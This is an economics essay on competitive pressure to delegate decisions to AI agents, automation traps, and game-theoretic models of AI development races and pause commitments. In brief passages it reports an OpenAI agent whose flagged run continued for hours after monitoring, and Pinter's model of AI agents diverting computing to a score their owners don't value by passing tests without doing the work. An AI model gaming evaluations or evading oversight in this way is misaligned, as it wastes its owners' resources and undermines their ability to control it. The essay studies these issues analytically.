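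People have kept most of the decisions. They still set the general direction of research, and senior staff decide whether to start a very expensive training run or release a model. There are early signs of change. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although people still supervise that work and approve the results.

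The companies with perhaps the most to gain from handing decisions to AI agents have kept human approval for choices that would be hard to reverse. This is some evidence against the argument that owners will give up approval as soon as they expect rivals to, at least for decisions of that importance. Pistillo and colleagues think human approval will not last, and report that the companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028.

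They attribute the handoff to "strategic advantages and competitive pressures" but do not measure how much rivalry contributes. Their argument about bottlenecks would apply equally to a company with no rivals, since its agents would also sit idle while people read the agents' work. Only their argument about an expected lasting lead involves competitors. Their main concern also differs from the argument in this section. They fear that companies will hand decisions to agents with aims of their own, and the harm from that would not depend on why the companies had hurried.

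People who review work afterwards have less control than people who approve it beforehand. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A shop owner who checks an agent's prices once a day instead of approving them in advance accepts a similar delay, with much smaller consequences.

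### Telling anticipation from selection

Researchers could first ask whether firms changed their practices or whether the firms that make up the industry changed. Let $a_i$ be the share of firm $i$'s decisions that agents make without approval, and $s_i$ its share of the industry's sales. The industry average is $A = \sum_i s_i a_i$, and its change over some years is

$$\Delta A = \sum_i s_i\,\Delta a_i + \sum_i a_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i \Delta a_i\,\Delta s_i.$$

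The first sum measures firms that hand over more decisions, the second measures sales that move towards firms that had already handed them over, and the third measures firms that hand over more decisions and gain sales at the same time.

Suppose ten shops each have a tenth of the sales, and two of them have handed all their pricing to agents, so $A$ is 20 per cent. Five years later $A$ is 60 per cent. If four more shops have handed over their pricing and every shop has kept its share of sales, the whole increase is in the first sum. If instead no shop has changed its practice, but the two with agents have each grown to 30 per cent of sales while the others have each shrunk to 5 per cent, the whole increase is in the second sum. Selection makes shops shrink or close, so we can look for it by counting those shops.

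A large first sum would not prove anticipation, because it also includes owners who copied a better-informed rival, reacted to lost sales or stopped requiring approval because their agents had become reliable. The dates of handovers would help distinguish these cases. An owner who hands over decisions before any nearby rival does cannot be reacting to a rival's handover. If she has no nearby rivals, as with the German petrol stations that had a local monopoly, she is not acting out of fear of them either. Anticipation would make early handovers most common where customers switch easily, rivals' methods are hard to see and catching up is slow, whereas reliable agents and high wages would make them common everywhere.

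Selection might also work against early adopters. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 46 per cent of the companies that had deployed AI quickly reported security, privacy or compliance problems. If such companies shrank, selection could lower average delegation to AI in the same years that anticipation raised it, and neither effect would be visible in the net change.

The most direct test would repeat the Italian trial with a different question. Researchers would tell a random half of owners how many of their rivals let agents act without approval, then observe who dropped approval over the following year. A company's software usually records when an agent received permission to act, so researchers would not have to rely on what owners said. If the records are complete, they would date a handover far more precisely than anyone dated the purchase of a hospital scanner. However, 25 per cent of the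 companies that had deployed AI at speed reported losing visibility, control or track of their agents' permissions.

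## Who loses when everyone adopts early, and what would let firms wait?

When both headphone shops let agents order their stock, each owner's profit before paying for the agents fell from 400 to 288. Customers gained because the shops sold 48 pairs instead of 40, at a lower price. If a customer's gain is the most she would have paid minus what she did pay, customers were 352 better off, while the two owners lost 224 between them. The net gain was 128, which falls to 18 if each agent costs 55.

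Some of the profit that owners lose goes to nobody. In the race over dates, the first shop paid 60 for an agent that would have cost it 30 seven years later, and customers gained nothing from the extra 30 unless the agent served them better during those years. Whether early adoption does harm depends on where the owners' lost profit goes and whether anyone outside the trade also loses.

### The case for adopting early

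Waiting also has drawbacks, as when two owners each leave it to the other to test a good agent first. Firms that underestimate how many rivals have adopted AI, as most did in the Italian and European trials, may invest too little in it if it is worth having. In that case, fear of rivals would push them closer to the right amount.

AI seems to raise output per worker. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, uses data from more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so a plain comparison could mistake their success for an effect of the technology. To avoid this, the study matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rates to predict adoption in Europe. It found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average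 in the short run. Employment did not fall, and workers at the firms that adopted AI earned more.

This is better evidence for adopting than for hurrying. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. Firms pay for that capital, so their profits may have risen much less than their productivity. A firm-level estimate also leaves out any sales that rivals lost. The gains went mostly to medium-sized and large firms, but in the trials small firms seemed to respond most to news about rivals. The trial estimates were imprecise, but if both patterns are real, the firms most likely to adopt out of fear gain the least from adopting.

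### A trap for owners as well as workers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can automate more than is good even for their owners. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves a wage, but the worker then has less to spend. Some of the lost spending would have gone to the firm and the rest to its competitors.

Their illustrative values show how large this effect can be. Suppose a worker earns 100 per task and AI does the same task for 30, so automating it saves 70. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their wages elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35. Fitting AI to a task also costs a firm 1 for each percentage point of its tasks that it has already automated.

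If the industry has seven firms of equal size, each bears a seventh of the lost sales, or 5 per task. Each firm keeps automating until the fitting cost reaches 65, which means it automates 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 per task and automate only 35 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers of firms, with gains and incomes averaged over all the jobs that existed before AI.

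| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Owner's gain per job | Workers' income per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 per cent | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| Two | 52.5 per cent | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| Seven | 65 per cent | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70 per cent | 0 | 51.0 |

With very many firms, automation leaves the owners no better or worse off, because lost sales and fitting costs use up everything they save on wages. Workers lose almost half their income. Better AI makes matters worse in this model. If an AI system also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm automates further to take sales from the others, but no firm gains sales when they all do this.

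An owner in this trap would automate 65 per cent of her tasks whatever she expected her rivals to do, because their layoffs reduce her sales by the same amount whether or not she automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the trap a prisoner's dilemma rather than a coordination failure, which firms could escape by agreeing on what to expect.

They reject most of the usual remedies because those remedies do not change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A universal basic income, paid equally to people with and without jobs, raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount, however much the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Retraining does help. If displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their wages instead of 30, the gap between how much the seven firms automate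 and how much would suit them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17.

Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the money to the industry's customers, but even if the seven owners gave away all their profits, they would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks. No owner would choose to share profits, because most of the extra spending would go to other firms. If five of the seven agreed to limit automation, those five would automate 45 per cent of their tasks, while the other two would stay at 65 per cent. Each member would earn more by breaking the agreement, and the other members could not easily detect this.

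A tax on each automated task directly reduces what a firm gains by automating. In the example the right rate is 30, the loss that automating a task imposes on the other six firms. Before counting the cost of fitting AI to a task, a firm then gains 70 − 30 − 5, or 35, from automating it, so the firm stops at 35 per cent of tasks. The government could return the money to the firms or spend it on the displaced workers. If it paid for retraining that worked, it could lower the tax over time.

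The size of the trap depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. The example assumes that headphone shop staff spend half their wages on headphones, which is unrealistic. If they spent 1 per cent, the gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 0.6. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them, so a model of a single industry understates the problem. That is a reason to worry about the whole economy, but it gives owners in any one trade very little reason to delay adoption together.

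The welfare measure also counts wages and profits but not what buyers save. In the basic model, firms produce just as much after automating, so prices fall when spending falls. Buyers who still have money gain some of what owners lose.

There is little sign yet that firms are caught in this trap. The BIS study found no short-run job losses, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale at which their effect would be easy to detect. Falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, especially in industries with many small competitors. A tax on automation would also be difficult in practice, because tax officials would have to work out which tasks a firm had automated, and firms could move the work abroad.

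### When a catastrophe would fall on everyone

A firm that causes lost sales bears part of the loss itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead considers two countries or companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. If either deploys an unsafe system, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The player that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130. The other gets no prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −200. Deploying first is therefore better by 70. The difference would still be 70 if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because both players have the same expected loss from it.

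A player would rather lead than follow when $\pi V > I$, where $V$ is the prize, $I$ is the deployment cost and $\pi$ is the probability that the system is safe. Here that means any prize above 12.5. But the leader expects to gain only if the prize exceeds 262.5, and the two players together expect to gain only if it exceeds 512.5, because the catastrophe would hit both. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 262.5, where players deploy although they expect to lose by it, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range by raising its upper limit while leaving the lower one unchanged.

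A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's system would be safe only 70 per cent of the time, deploying first lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth another 100. This part of the gain does grow with the size of the catastrophe, so the player most worried about disaster may race hardest.

The cancellation depends on comparing leading with following. If neither player deploys, each gets 0, which is far better than −130. Tan leaves out this outcome because he assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the catastrophe is severe enough.

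Using the same invented numbers, suppose each player must decide without seeing the other's choice, and that if both deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so each expects −165. Compared with waiting, a player gains 35 by deploying if its rival deploys, and loses 130 if its rival waits. Deploying is therefore the better choice only if the player thinks its rival is more than 79 per cent likely to deploy. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the threshold would be 98 per cent. The size of the disaster affects the decision only if the player thinks its rival might wait.

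Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that can each permanently stop developing their technology. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While the more advanced firm keeps developing, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk ends, and they keep earning from what they have built.

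If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit from advancing while the rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. In this case the size of the risk does restrain the firms, although competition may still push them further than a firm without a rival would go.

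The result weakens if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time read in years, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 per cent, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Two firms that expect each other to race for ever will both keep racing if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. With so large a risk, even slow information is therefore enough to rule out an endless race between firms that trust each other to be rational.

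They then assume each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. Suppose news takes two years on average. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent, both always race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17 per cent, racing until disaster is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and it quickly becomes unlikely as that chance rises.

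Faster news does not always help. It makes stopping first more worthwhile, because the rival responds sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. In the same example, with trust at about 8 per cent, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 28 months. They can't agree if it takes between 7 and 28 months, because each would rather wait for proof. Below 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

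In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and restart, and safety research advances steadily in the background. Disaster can happen only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. The firms can either race or keep their technology level with safety research.

If the risk from racing is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is high, firms pace themselves and universal racing is not an equilibrium. In between, either can be an equilibrium. In one numerical case from that middle range, each firm is worth 0.40 per unit of its current yearly profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it does better to race if it expects its rival to race, although both would prefer that both pace. Faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which pacing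 can be an equilibrium, because a firm gives up less growth by advancing only as fast as that research.

The main differences between the three models are in what a firm can do and what it expects if it holds back.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, stopping for good | Fudenberg and Koh, pausing and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player chooses | when to deploy | when to stop developing | how fast to develop, at every moment |
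| What it expects if it holds back | the rival deploys | a rational rival stops too, once it learns of it | the rival catches up, then may match its pace |
| Source of the risk | the first deployment | each further advance of the leader | the leader being ahead of safety research |
| Effect of a greater risk | none on the choice between leading and following | the race ends sooner | pacing becomes easier to sustain |

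Tan's conclusion that voluntary agreements are unlikely to work assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. He compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later research. Fudenberg and Koh work out how a rival would respond, so their results are more useful for judging whether restraint is possible, but they assume only two firms, both of which know how the risk grows.

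### What carries over to firms that use AI

All three models describe developers of AI, whose work creates the danger. A headphone shop that lets an agent set its prices doesn't advance the technology, and when it stops using agents, it doesn't slow anyone else's research. Most of its mistakes cost the shop itself money. It also wouldn't win the whole market permanently by moving first, as the leader does in Tan's model.

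Losses that all users share do carry over. Suppose a scandal over AI pricing would cost each of 500 online shops 100, because customers would stop trusting the whole trade. Each shop that lets its agent act without approval raises the chance of a scandal by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.1 to its own expected loss and 49.9 to the other shops' combined expected loss. If dropping approval saves each shop 5, all 500 owners drop it. The chance of a scandal is then 50 per cent, and each shop has saved 5 but has an expected loss of 50.

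Tan's player faces the same catastrophe from its rival even if it holds back. The shop owner would reduce the danger by holding back, but so slightly that she may as well ignore the effect. Her situation is closer to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's trap, in which a firm bears only a small share of the damage.

The gradual loss of human influence over companies and governments has the same structure. No single shop owner's choice noticeably affects it. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms respond to each other's restraint, but that would be hard in an economy with thousands of firms that rarely know how the others make decisions.

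### Do markets punish hasty adopters?

An owner who hands over pricing too soon and sells headphones below cost bears the loss herself. Customers may leave a shop that treats them badly, and an insurer may charge it more. Markets can penalize firms in this way for adopting too early if outsiders can see the harm and trace it to the firm.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a less direct restraint. In his model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both profit and a score their owners don't value, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. The owners cannot fully control how the agents use the capacity.

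When agents divert capacity, less useful AI is available, so firms want fewer workers to go with it. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI more profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. Such a loss reduces profits but does not change the agents' scores, so an agent that expects one has less reason to do useful work and diverts more. If all agents do this, the loss becomes more likely. The economy can end up with little diversion or a lot, depending on what the agents expect. Two shop owners can fall into the same kind of self-fulfilling behaviour, but here the agents form the expectations.

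Every firm in the model pays the same lower wage, including one whose own agents caused the trouble, so a hasty owner faces no extra penalty and a careful owner gets no reward. Agents who do exactly what their owners want divert nothing, so this kind of market discipline could not stop them from carrying out a price war that both owners regret.

Pinter finds that private owners may invest too much in AI because each ignores the risk that its agents create for others. But in an example with two industries, they invest too little in one of them. Using more AI to make devices makes software scarcer and more expensive, so agents in the software industry do more useful work, and total diversion falls. A charge on AI then raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, which makes a uniform tax on automation harder to defend.

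Pinter finds that if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. But firms can do better if they all move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. To judge how serious the problem is, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence because the models were estimating the behaviour of systems like themselves.

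### Matching the remedy to the reason for haste

The right remedy for the headphone shops choosing between managers and agents depends on what a lone adopter would earn. The shops face a coordination game if that shop would earn 9 and a prisoner's dilemma if it would earn 12.

In the coordination game, a binding promise from one owner is enough to let both wait. Suppose she signs a contract with her staff that forbids her to hand over pricing for five years. Her rival now earns 10 by keeping his manager and 9 by handing over pricing, so he keeps his manager, and she loses nothing by promising first. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would hand over pricing and earn 12, leaving her with 4. Both owners must therefore commit, and each must be able to enforce the other's commitment.

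A yearly charge on handing over, such as a tax or an expected fine, changes both games. The table shows how sure an owner must be that her rival will hand over for her to hand over too.

| Yearly charge | Lone adopter would earn 9 | Lone adopter would earn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | more than 25 per cent | hands over whatever she expects |
| 1 | more than 50 per cent | hands over whatever she expects |
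| 2.5 | more than 88 per cent | more than 50 per cent |
| Above 3 | never hands over | never hands over |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner facing a charge of 2.5 still hands over if she expects her rival to, but she is willing to hold back if he does. A believable assurance that he will hold back can then persuade her to do the same. Governments may therefore succeed by combining a moderate charge with an agreement where either one alone would fail.

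Owners would welcome either remedy, but customers would lose the lower prices that competing agents bring. A contract between the shops not to use agents could amount to an agreement to keep prices high, which competition authorities exist to prevent. The case for helping firms to wait is strongest when haste would harm someone other than a customer, or when the money spent on hurrying benefits nobody.

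Telling firms how many of their rivals have adopted can help or harm. Suppose an owner in the coordination game estimated how likely her rival was to adopt from the share of European firms that had invested in AI. She would keep her manager if she trusted the firms' average guess of 16 per cent, but dismiss him if she learned that the true figure was 28 per cent. Publishing adoption rates makes sense where firms invest too little, but here it would lead more owners to the worse outcome.

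If firms hurry only because a rule rewards the fastest, as in electronic trading, changing that rule removes the reason to hurry. If they hurry because they could not catch up later, suppliers can help by letting any customer switch to a prepared agent within days.

For a shared catastrophe, Tan proposes raising the cost of unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the example where the catastrophe costs each player 1,000, the leader would have to face a penalty of 2,000, their combined loss, if its system proved unsafe. Because nobody could collect a penalty after a global disaster, he suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. No developer could deposit twice the cost of such a disaster, so he presents the figure as a goal to move toward and expects smaller deposits to deter some unsafe deployment.

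To achieve the same result by sharing alone, the leader would have to promise its rival about 49 per cent of the prize. That would leave little reason to be first, but a country that expected its rival to dominate it militarily might not believe it would receive its share. Tan does not expect a smaller accident to slow the race by itself, because even if it raised estimates of the catastrophe's harm, that harm would still cancel out of the decision to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms can respond to each other, news of a greater risk would make them stop sooner or pace themselves more readily.

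### A promise that depends on rivals

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both described a coordination game. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to Fudenberg and Koh.

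The next month, Anthropic changed its own commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's old pledge applied whatever its rivals did. An unconditional pledge like this is valuable if developers are in a coordination game, because one firm's binding promise can be enough to make another hold back. But if each firm is better off developing regardless of what the others do, the pledge simply gives someone else the lead. Anthropic's change makes sense if the company had come to believe it was in the second situation, or doubted that its rivals would respond. The change also showed rivals how little the old pledge had bound the company, since Anthropic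 could withdraw it on its own.

The new rule gives a close competitor no assurance that its rival will pause. If two developers are level and both follow the rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both would rather pause together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes an equilibrium in which level firms both pause when safety research has fallen slightly behind, and a firm slightly ahead may wait for its rival to catch up. A promise to pause for as long as the other developer pauses would fit that equilibrium better, provided each could check on the other.

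By September 2026 Amodei was calling for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits, much as a pact between the headphone shops would protect the shops' profits.

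The companies gave up little by making their statements, but in a coordination game even statements like these can change what rivals expect. The statements are hard to check because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is moderate, firms can keep pace with each other only if the delay between internal use and release is short enough. If the delay is longer, a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Rivals can already see what a company has released, so tools for checking a pause would be most useful if they revealed what the company was still developing.
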